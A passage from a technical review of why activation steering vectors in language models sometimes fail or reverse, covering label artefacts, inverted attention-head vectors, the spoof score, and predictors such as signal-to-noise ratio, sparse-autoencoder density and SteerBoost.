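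Balancing the labels makes the letters cancel in the averaged activations, but later layers can still turn the resulting vector into a stronger push on one letter than the other. The labels explained much of the variation in slopes in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so there must be other causes.

Steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Average steerability in Llama and in Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Steerability also carried over fairly well when the prompt changed. When Tan and colleagues built vectors with a plain prompt and applied them with prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, steerability in the old and new settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

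If the datasets cause the problem, better prompts for building the vectors might help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, always in the same plain format. They counted an input as anti-steerable if its logit difference fell at a strength of 1, which differs slightly from checking for a negative slope across seven strengths.

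All seven prompt types had a positive effect when averaged over all the datasets, and none was clearly better than the rest. But each had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of inputs. For individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. In the six least steerable datasets, even the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that even in the six most steerable datasets, steering pushed the output the wrong way for between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs. Vectors from different prompt types did about equally well on the same datasets but often had different effects on the same input. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual inputs were even negatively correlated. So whether an input is anti-steerable depends on the vector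 as well as on the input.

Reversing the vector doesn't help here. If the original moves 35% of inputs the wrong way at a small strength, the reversed vector will move about 65% the wrong way.

### Whether poor separation explains these reversals

Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when a vector doesn't cleanly separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it. They place each activation on the line that runs through the two groups' averages and compute the discriminability index:

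$$d' = \frac{|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2}\right)}}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the groups' average positions on the line, and $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap a lot.

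Datasets with a higher $d'$ had fewer anti-steerable inputs. This makes sense if a low $d'$ means the behaviour has no single direction in the model, so the average over many pairs describes few of them well. Braun's thesis treats the effect of answer labels as a case of this, where pairs with different labels pull the vector in different directions.

Low discriminability probably explains part of the difference between datasets, but it explains the reversals themselves less well. The evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model, and vague questions in a dataset could cause both overlapping activations and erratic steering. Reversals also occur in the most steerable datasets, where they must have some other cause. Since $d'$ is one number for a whole dataset, it can't predict which inputs will show reversals.

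*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering across 50 behaviours. That study measured the distance between the two groups without dividing by their spread, and it scored average behaviour in generated text rather than reversals. It therefore doesn't directly contradict Braun and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that their result holds for free text.

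More fundamentally, $d'$ describes where activations lie, but the sign of the response depends on how later layers process a change in those activations. The gradient $g(x)$ does not appear in the formula. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes the related point about average effects that steering fails when the direction separating the examples doesn't align with the model's projection to its output.

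### Vectors that follow the label instead of the meaning

Labels can completely determine a steering vector's effect if they stay fixed while the vector is built, as they did in the relabelling test by Gao and colleagues described earlier.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviours whose acceptability depends on context. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is "expected" of the chef and "taboo" for the engineer. To build a vector from "taboo" to "expected", they subtracted the activation for the engineer from the activation for the chef and averaged the differences over many such pairs. They read both activations just before the answer, when a model that gets both questions right is about to write "C" for the chef and "A" for the engineer. The difference can therefore contain a direction for writing "C" instead of "A" as well as one for social approval.

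With the original labels, both directions raise "C". If the labels are then exchanged, so that A means "expected" and C means "taboo", a push towards the old letters is exactly a push away from the intended meaning. The table shows the average change in log-likelihood over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

| Meanings of A, B and C | Change in favour of the old letters | Change in favour of the intended meaning |
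|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

How much the vector still favours the intended meaning depends on how the new labels line up with the old ones. Only two of the five new assignments reverse the average, but the original score of 4.63 is unreliable for all five.

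Relabelling could have confused the models, which chose correctly among three options only about half the time even without steering. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated a version of the test using only the pairs that a model answered correctly under all six assignments, and the preference for the old letters remained.

"The old letter" could still mean either the label C or the third row, because C was always in the third row. To separate the two, the researchers varied the meanings, the order of the rows and the set of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3), which gave 108 combinations. In one combination, X means "expected", Y means "taboo" and Z means "normal", and the options appear in the order Z, X, Y. If a vector from "taboo" to "expected" follows meaning, it should raise X relative to Y. If it follows the label's place in its series, from first to third, it should raise Z relative to X.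 If it follows the rows, from first to third, it should raise Y relative to Z.

The place in the series scored higher than the row in all four models. It also scored higher than the meaning in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, by the widest margin in Mistral (2.02 against 0.35). In Qwen 2.5, the meaning scored higher (2.20 against 1.55). The effect was much weaker with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 than with A/B/C in every model, so the vector is at least partly tied to the actual letters.

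#### The part of the vector that carries the effect

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. For many training prompts, they computed the gradient of the logit difference between each pair of letters. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, were enough to describe nearly all of these gradients. They split the steering vector into the part along those directions and the part at right angles to them, and steered with each separately.

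The part along the letter directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared norm, or about 39% of its length, and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector, with 84.6% of the squared norm, kept 1.0% of the effect.

Some of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers chose the directions because they change the letters' logits, so a vector at right angles to them should barely change which letter the model picks. The more informative comparison is with random vectors of the same length along the same directions, which had only about 4% as much effect on the letters. The effect must therefore depend on the steering vector's particular direction within that small set. The test measured only letter choices, so it doesn't show that the other 84.6% has no effect when the model writes free text.

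#### When labels matter less

Reading the activations before the question and options appear reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. This doesn't solve the problem, because the effect on meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, which left almost no steering.

Averaging the vectors built under all six assignments worked better. With this balanced vector, the answers of the models as a group followed meaning more than the old letters, and only Mistral's still followed the letters slightly more. The score under the original labels fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of the apparent success had depended on the letters. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The letter test was fairly easy because it used the same six assignments that went into the vector.

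The published Llama 2 vectors for hallucination and refusal also kept 94% to 110% of their original effect when (A) and (B) were exchanged. Their protocol steers earlier in the network, and depth seems to matter. In the NormBank tests, vectors that Gao and colleagues had made equally long slightly favoured meaning at half of the model's depth and favoured the old letters at three quarters.

Results also differ between tasks. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, three models favoured the old letters under every new assignment, while Qwen always favoured meaning. The Social Chemistry 101 experiment, which favoured meaning, used different layers and a different steering strength, so the dataset may not be the reason for that result.

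Copying activations between prompts can also push the output the wrong way. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) copied a whole activation from one multiple-choice prompt into another, which should transfer the first prompt's choice. This gave the right answer in 75.3% of pairs when both prompts used the original letters. When the second prompt used digits, it gave the right answer in only 7.3% of pairs, compared with 32% without intervention. In 44.0% of the pairs with digits, the model wrote the first prompt's letter, which was not among the options.

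A steering vector can pick up answer words as well as answer letters. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built by contrasting a model's right answers with its wrong ones. On contradictory sentence pairs, the models' right answers were almost always "contradiction" and their wrong answers "entailment". A vector built from these answers mostly captures a preference for the first word over the second, and shuffling the answer letters doesn't prevent this. On pairs where "entailment" is correct, the vector would push the model towards the wrong answer.

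### Vectors that detect a behaviour and suppress it

A steering vector's average effect can also be consistently opposite to the intended one. The clearest examples come from attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. Researchers can build a difference-of-means vector from a single head's output and add it to that output.

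Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a well-known method, does this for many heads at once. It ranks the heads by how well their vectors distinguish texts with the behaviour from texts without it, then steers the highest-ranked heads, all with the same sign. The method therefore assumes that a vector that points towards the behaviour in existing text will also produce the behaviour when added.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, show that this assumption often fails. They call a vector inverted if it detects the behaviour well but the behaviour becomes less common as steering strength rises, with a decline that is fairly steady and large overall.

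They measure detection by AUC, which is the chance that a random text with the behaviour scores higher along the vector than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They measure steadiness by the rank correlation between strength and behaviour, which is −1 if every increase in strength lowers the score. The size of the inverted effect is

$$\max_{\lambda \le 0} \bar{R}(\lambda) \; - \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \bar{R}(\lambda)$$

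where $\bar{R}(\lambda)$ is the average behaviour score at strength $\lambda$. Only strengths at which the model still answers properly count. If the score reaches 0.8 with negative steering and drops to 0.3 with positive steering, the inverted effect is 0.5. One of the vectors for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had exactly that effect, with an AUC of 0.97 and a rank correlation of −1.

Torop and colleagues searched Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for vectors concerning corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked the three strongest inverted and three strongest regular vectors, then measured all 90 again on new questions. They also found one inverted vector in Llama 3.1 8B and one in Ministral 8B. The Ministral vector was very strong, with an AUC of 0.97 and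 an inverted effect of 0.77.

Picking the strongest cases shows that inverted vectors exist, but it can't show how common they are. For that, Torop and colleagues counted all the vectors in Gemma that detected a concept well and had a nearly steady effect, over the five concepts together. They did the same for whole-layer outputs, which are the usual place to add a steering vector:

| | Candidates | Inverted, effect at least 0.1 | Regular, effect at least 0.1 | Inverted, effect at least 0.3 | Regular, effect at least 0.3 |
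|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 95 | 42 | 52 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 9 |

About two thirds of the heads had neither kind of effect. Of the 180 that had one, 47% were inverted, so knowing that a head detects the concept is almost no help in predicting which way it will push the output. Detection predicted the direction better for layer outputs, where the largest inverted effect was only 0.25.

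*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard contrastive vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks it tested. This result is hard to reconcile with the count in Gemma. Part of the gap could come from the criteria, because the Gemma count excludes every vector with a poor AUC or an erratic effect. Those criteria would probably also exclude the negative averages that Braun and colleagues found in their least steerable datasets. Until someone applies the same definition of inversion to several models, it would be unwise to treat it as a problem of attention heads alone.

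#### Why discriminability is no explanation here

Poor separation can't explain inverted vectors, because good separation is part of their definition. If positions along the vector follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.7, and the usual cutoff of 0.85 to about 1.5. Inverted vectors also have a strong and steady effect in the wrong direction, whereas a vector that is mostly noise should have a weak and inconsistent effect.

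In terms of the earlier formula, detection depends on how the activations of existing texts line up with $v$, while the response depends on $g(x)\cdot v$, and the two can have opposite signs. Water from a building's sprinklers indicates a fire, but adding more water doesn't make the fire bigger. Some heads might similarly become active when a behaviour is present and push against it. This is only a guess, since Torop and colleagues did not trace what the heads do.

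A vector is inverted if its average score is negative, even if it steers some inputs the right way. Because the average is reliably negative, reversing the vector's sign makes it useful. Anti-steerable inputs present the opposite problem, where the average is usually fine but some inputs move the wrong way.

### Predicting a head's sign without generating text

To find the sign of each head, Torop and colleagues look at how steering it changes the heads in later layers, which they can measure before the model generates any text. One could also steer each head, generate answers and have a judge score them, but with hundreds of heads and many strengths this would take a lot of compute.

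They start by running the model on questions with no answers attached, with and without steering the candidate head. At the last token of the question they record the output of a later head that also detects the concept well. They take the inner product of that output with the later head's own vector, and average the change over all the questions. To make heads comparable, they divide by the standard deviation of the unsteered inner products:

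$$\kappa_\lambda = \frac{\text{average change in the later head's inner product}}{\text{standard deviation of its unsteered inner product}}$$

They repeat this at several strengths and take the slope of $\kappa_\lambda$ against $\lambda$, then average the slopes over all the later heads that detect the concept well. They call the result the spoof score, because adding a vector makes a head's output look as if the concept were present, whether or not it is.

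Suppose a later head's inner products normally have a standard deviation of 2, and steering at a strength of 5 lowers them by 1 on average. Then $\kappa_5$ is −0.5. If a strength of −5 raises them by the same amount, the slope is −0.1. If two other later heads have slopes of −0.06 and +0.01, the spoof score is −0.05. Steering makes the candidate head's own output more similar to the concept, but the later heads, taken together, respond as they would to less of it. The method therefore predicts that the vector is inverted.

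The sign of the spoof score was right for 82% of the 90 selected vectors. Ranking the vectors by their scores separated inverted from regular ones with an AUC of 0.91, which rose to 0.99 on the 36 vectors whose effects were both large and steady. The predictor needed no training on labelled examples of inversion.

But 82% probably overstates how well it does on an ordinary head. All 90 vectors were among the strongest of their kind, and most heads that detect a concept well have no strong, steady effect in either direction. For those heads, the sign of the score may mean little, though a wrong sign also does less harm when the effect is small.

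For corrigibility in Gemma, scoring 128 heads at 21 strengths took 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. Torop and colleagues estimate that generating the answers instead would take 127 hours, plus about $166 for the judge.

As Torop and colleagues stress, the method measures a correlate of inversion rather than its cause. The later heads' reaction indicates which way the output will probably move, but it doesn't show that those heads cause the change.

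### What happens when the signs are corrected

Torop and colleagues tested this in practice by running ITI twice, once as usual and once with the sign reversed for every head whose spoof score was negative. They did this for three models and five concepts, trying both to increase and to decrease each behaviour, for a total of 30 experiments. A judge scored the free-text answers. For each method, they used the number of heads and the steering strength that had worked best on separate questions, among settings where no more than 5% of those answers were degraded.

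Correcting the signs improved 27 of the 30 results, by between 0.9% and 138%. The percentages are hard to interpret because most of the scores run from 1 to 4 and so can't fall to zero. The actual scores for refusal in Gemma are clearer:

| Refusal in Gemma 3 12B | Steering towards refusal | Steering away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Ordinary ITI | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| ITI without the heads predicted to be inverted | 2.73 | 2.26 |
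| ITI with those heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Ordinary ITI had almost no effect in either direction. Leaving out the suspect heads helped, which suggests they had been cancelling the effect of the others. Reversing them helped more, so they were useful but had the wrong sign. This comparison covers only one model and one concept.

The 90 vectors came from lettered questions, so an inverted effect on letters could in principle be another case of a vector following labels. Labels can't explain the improvement in the 30 ITI experiments, because those vectors came from written answers and the judge scored written answers.

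All three failures were in Qwen. When the aim was to reduce refusal, ordinary ITI lowered the score from 2.66 to 2.21, while the corrected version raised it slightly, to 2.72. When the aim was to increase truthfulness, ordinary ITI reached 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the corrected version reached 0.86. Torop and colleagues don't explain these cases. In the refusal experiment, including later heads with slightly lower AUCs in the spoof score lowered the corrected version's score from 2.72 to 2.44, so the choice of heads to average over may be part of the problem.

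Torop and colleagues chose the number of heads separately for each method, so some of the improvement might have come from that choice. They therefore also compared the two methods on the questions used for choosing the settings, giving both the same number of heads in each comparison. The corrected version won 147 of 180 comparisons, by a median of 0.211. When it lost, the median margin was 0.051.

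The same spoof scores worked for a different intervention, Activation Transport, which rescales a head's output as well as shifting it. Swapping the "increase" and "decrease" versions for heads with negative spoof scores improved all six results, which covered one concept in each of the three models. For myopia in Qwen, the score when steering towards the behaviour rose from 1.83 to 2.54. Because the spoof scores were not recalculated for the new method, the inversion seems to depend more on the head and its place in the network than on the steering method.

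## Predicting whether a steering vector will work

The spoof score predicts the direction of a head's effect from steered runs that stop before the model writes anything. Some predictors need only the activations used to build the vector, or the weights of a sparse autoencoder. Others use the first tokens of the steered answer, and only these forecast what will happen on a single prompt. The rest forecast an average over many prompts.

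### From the activations used to build the vector

A contrastive steering vector describes its training questions well only if their activation differences point roughly the same way. Braun and colleagues measure this with directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i\cdot v}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

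Here $\delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also use a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the squared length of the vector with the spread of the activations:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

$\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+})$ is the variance of the activations with the behaviour, summed over dimensions, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})$ is the same sum for the activations without it.

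Three invented datasets of two questions each show how the measures differ. All three give the steering vector $(2, 0)$.

| | Question 1, without → with the behaviour | Question 2, without → with the behaviour | Agreement | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) → (2, 0.5) | (0, 0) → (2, −0.5) | 0.97 | 16 |
| Differences disagree | (0, 0) → (2, 2) | (0, 0) → (2, −2) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Questions far apart | (0, 0) → (2, 0) | (0, 6) → (2, 6) | 1.00 | 0.22 |

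Where the differences disagree, they are $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$. Each has a length of 2.83 and a cosine of 0.71 with the vector. The activations with the behaviour have a variance of 4 and the ones without it have none, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1. Where the questions are far apart, the behaviour still changes both activations in exactly the same way. Subtraction removes the content of the questions, so agreement is perfect, but the ratio counts that content as noise. (The discriminability index $d'$ would be infinite for all three datasets, because none of the spread lies along the vector.)

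Only experiments can show which measure predicts steering better. Braun and colleagues found that, among their 36 datasets, those with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the least steerable datasets, the differences pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to the vector. Braun concludes in the thesis that steering along a single straight direction is too simple for behaviours like these, though the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

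Bhattarai and Alhanai tested more widely, on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build a vector at each layer and compute the predictors, and the other half to measure steerability. Each combination of dataset and layer gave one data point.

| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
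| Pearson correlation with steerability, by model | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Rank correlation with steerability, by model | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.81 |

The ratio and agreement predict about equally well. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the ratio the best predictor, but agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models. More elaborate descriptions of the two sets of activations did worse. For instance, the number of dimensions over which the differences vary had a Pearson correlation of only 0.16 to 0.39.

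Layer depth alone could produce a correlation if middle layers had both high ratios and strong steering. To check, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated the remainders, which in effect compares datasets at the same layer. Across all the models, the correlation was still 0.74. Subtracting each dataset's average instead, which compares layers within a dataset, also gave 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.56, compared with 0.72 when comparing datasets. The ratio is therefore probably better for choosing between datasets than for choosing a layer.

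#### How much of the correlation comes from the vector's length

Vector length may explain part of these correlations. When all the individual differences have the same length, directional agreement is the vector's length divided by theirs, as in the example above (2/2.83 = 0.71). Differences that point in many directions partly cancel, so a scattered dataset gives a shorter vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai add each vector at its own length, so a strength of 1 changes the activations less when the dataset is scattered. The slope would then be low even if the direction were good, and raising the strength could fix that.

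The paper's breakdown of the ratio is consistent with this. On the 26 personality datasets, the squared length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models, not far below the full ratio's 0.58 to 0.81. In the two Llama models, the squared length had almost no correlation with steerability (−0.03 and 0.12), while the ratio had correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. The problem could still be present in the Llama models, because a steering vector's effect probably depends on its length relative to the activations, which the ratio also reflects. Rescaling all the vectors to the same relative length before steering would show how much of the ratio's correlation with steerability remains.

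#### Whether a high ratio means the right direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high ratio predicts steering because it means the vector has recovered the behaviour's true direction. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they tested the idea with artificial activations. Each was a sum of one chosen "true" direction and between 20 and 120 randomly chosen others. Examples with and without the behaviour differed only in the average amount of the true direction. Across 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of other active directions was much weaker, at −0.33.

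A short calculation shows why the first correlation is so high. If the examples are independent, the computed vector is the true difference plus random noise that shrinks as the number of pairs $N$ grows. Its cosine $c$ with the true direction is then roughly

$$c^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{N \cdot \text{SNR}}$$

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97. The artificial test therefore mostly measures whether there are enough examples to average out the noise.

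Real datasets usually have enough examples. When Braun and colleagues drew different random samples of 200 to 500 examples for the same type of prompt, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99, yet steerability still varied greatly between datasets. It seems more likely that the average difference in a poor dataset is precise but partly reflects something other than the behaviour, such as an answer letter. The artificial data contained no unrelated differences of this kind.

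There may not be a single true direction to recover. Braun and colleagues' vectors for the same questions but different prompt types worked about equally well, yet their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, so at least one must be 43 degrees or more from any proposed true direction. The ratio and directional agreement are useful predictors on these datasets, but the explanation for why they work is in doubt.

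### The 50 behaviours where separation predicted nothing

These results seem to conflict with the null result on 50 behaviours mentioned earlier. That result comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, in which Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards personality traits, personas such as a pirate, formatting habits, misbehaviour such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the free-text answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between a vector's separation and its average score was −0.045 and the rank correlation was −0.122, neither of which is distinguishable from zero with 50 behaviours.

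This may be because Bas and Novak didn't divide by the spread. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's tests of the same Llama model, leaving out the variance removed the linear correlation, even on multiple-choice questions.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks. The rank correlation for the squared length was still 0.49, well above what Bas and Novak found. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled all the layers, and activations tend to get longer with depth, which could weaken the correlation for a raw length. Bas and Novak used a single layer, so they didn't have this problem.

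As they added training examples, the difference between the groups shrank but steering improved, which is another sign that raw separation is a poor measure. Averaging over more examples would produce this pattern, because a small sample leaves noise in the vector and noise makes the vector longer.

The other possible explanation is that Bas and Novak measured the score of the steered answers without subtracting the baseline. Steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits, and it is unclear what the answers scored without steering.

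Good free-text answers also require more than a shift in a logit difference. A vector for Marie Curie might separate its training texts perfectly and still work badly, because answering as Curie requires facts about her life. For public figures, steered answers averaged 51.4, compared with 89.1 when the same model was prompted instead. Steering also cut the average relevance of the answers to 44 out of 100, which the slope on a lettered question would not show.

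The missing normalisation probably explains some of the conflict, and the unsubtracted baseline could easily explain the rest, though it is hard to say how much each contributes. Bas and Novak also describe separation in one place as a difference in trait scores. If they calculated it that way, it did not measure activations, and there is no conflict. Computing the ratio for the same 50 vectors and subtracting each behaviour's unsteered score would resolve most of this uncertainty. For now, the evidence that the ratio predicts steering covers multiple-choice logits but not free text.

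Like $d'$, the ratio and directional agreement describe a whole dataset, so even on multiple-choice questions they can only forecast an average or a share. How well such a forecast helps predict the effect on a single question depends on how widely the effects vary relative to their average. If the slopes in a dataset follow a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, predicting an increase every time is right for 69% of questions. If the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is the same, it is right for only 54%, even if the forecast of the average is perfect.

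### From the weights of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of steering vectors, and testing each one at several strengths takes a lot of computation. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the autoencoder's weights how strongly a feature must be steered to have an effect. They steered with each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and the 50 decoder vectors most similar to it.

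Features in crowded parts of the dictionary needed less strength. The table shows the rank correlation between density and the required strength, for the features that reached the threshold:

| Model and layer | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
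| Gemma-2 2B, layer 24 | 54 | −0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0.01 |

Khan and colleagues also tested how well the weights separate features that need a strength of 3 or less from the others. The AUC ranged from 0.610 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.822 in Gemma-2 9B, both at layer 20.

Chance does not explain the better results. When the researchers shuffled the predictors among the features, 95% of the correlations were below about 0.2. They also compared density with a small test in which they steered each feature once at a strength of 1 and measured the change in refusals. In Gemma-2 2B with a larger dictionary, density correlated more strongly with the required strength than the test did (rank correlations of −0.435 and −0.339).

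Density predicts how features rank by the strength they need, but not the strength itself. A regression on the predictors explained at most 7% of the variance in strength on features left out of the fit. There was little variance to explain, because 87 of the 88 features that worked at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The measure of refusal was also crude. It relied on matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" and missed 34 of 80 refusals in a check against a separate judge.

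The signal was weak near the end of the network, where almost half of the features in Gemma-2 9B never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues correctly say that density predicts whether a feature works at all in Qwen3, but the relationship is the reverse of the one in Gemma. The 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones, so someone who applied the rule from Gemma would favour the wrong features.

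A crowded region of the dictionary may mark directions that the model itself uses a lot. This is more likely than Khan and colleagues' suggestion that steering with a crowded feature also activates its neighbours, which add to the effect. Their explanation can't be quite right, because the autoencoder plays no part in the steered run, so the model receives the same vector whether the dictionary contains 50 similar ones or none. In Gemma-2 9B, the neighbours of easy features were also closer to the average refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.129 against 0.038 for the neighbours of hard features. But Khan and colleagues computed that direction by averaging the features under study, so features in a large cluster would be close to it in any case.

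The prediction also depends partly on steering. The researchers first selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then briefly steered with each one and dropped those that barely changed the output. They used the weights only to rank the features that remained.

#### Predicting side effects

Steering a feature may have large side effects even when it needs little strength. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is the cosine similarity between the changes in the logits in different contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

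The predictors included crowding in the dictionary, how features are active together, and the effect a feature's vector would have on the logits if it went straight to the output. Duan fitted a regression on some features and tested it on others. Each baseline used only how often a feature is active or only how strongly. Duan then picked the unseen features predicted to be cleanest and messiest, and steered with both groups on new text.

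| | Rank correlation with collateral spread | Average gain over the frequency baseline | What picking "clean" features improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.556 | +0.390 | Stability and collateral spread |
| Pythia 70M | 0.613 | +0.421 | Stability |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.381 | +0.193 | Collateral spread, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.631 | +0.451 | Collateral spread |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect on the logits. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%, and the predictions of stability failed once Duan controlled for effect strength. The gains over the activation-strength baseline were smaller but positive in all four models, from +0.182 in Gemma to +0.386 in Llama.

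The best single predictor changed from model to model. It was crowding in GPT-2, the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama (when predicting collateral spread), and the length of the detecting vector in Gemma. Even in the same Llama model, picking clean features improved stability instead of collateral spread when the dictionary was four times as large. Anyone using this method on a new model would first have to steer with a few hundred features to fit the regression.

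Crowding may therefore have a downside. In Khan and colleagues' Gemma models, more crowded features tended to need less strength, while in GPT-2 they tended to cause more collateral spread (a rank correlation of 0.466). However, neither study measured both strength and spread on the same features, and a feature that needs less strength might do less damage in practice because it would be steered at a lower strength.

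Like the signal-to-noise ratio, these methods predict averages. They give each feature a single required strength or stability score, computed across all the prompts or contexts.

### From the first tokens of the answer

Predicting whether steering will work on a single prompt requires information about that prompt. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the steered model write six tokens, then use a method called SteerBoost to predict from the model's internal state how the full answer will turn out.

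To train it, they generated 1.42 million steered answers, a dataset they named ASTEER. It covers 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a lawyer, with 50 prompts and three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). The vectors were either differences of means or the weights of a probe, added at 45 and 18 strengths respectively. A judge gave each answer one of three labels:

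- under-steered, if the answer is coherent but lacks the concept
- successful, if it is coherent and has the concept
- over-steered, if it no longer answers the prompt properly.

The judge's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600 answers, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Fan and colleagues excluded prompts that produced the concept without steering, so a success reflects a change from the baseline. Across all steering strengths, only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and method.

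#### Comparing steered and unsteered states

SteerBoost runs the model twice. The steered model first writes its six tokens, and the unsteered model then reads the prompt followed by those tokens. Because the text is identical in both passes, any difference between the internal states comes from the vector.

The predictor compares the two passes at four of the tokens and seven layers, starting where the vector enters. Suppose the vector is $(1, 0)$ and at some later layer the unsteered state is $(1, 1)$ and the steered one is $(3, 2)$. The difference is $(2, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the vector, so it still points mostly in the vector's direction. If the steered state were $(1, 3)$, the difference would be $(0, 2)$ and the cosine would be 0. Other inputs include the size of the difference, how these quantities change from token to token, the vector's length and the steering strength.

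All of this is the input to a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Fan and colleagues trained the trees on 120 concepts, then tested them on new prompts for those concepts and on 30 concepts that were not in the training data.

They report macro-F1. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of actual cases found). Macro-F1 averages the three labels equally, so a predictor can't score well by ignoring the rare ones. Always choosing a label that covers half of the cases would give an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22. The results for difference-of-means vectors, across the three models, were:

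| Inputs | Known concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
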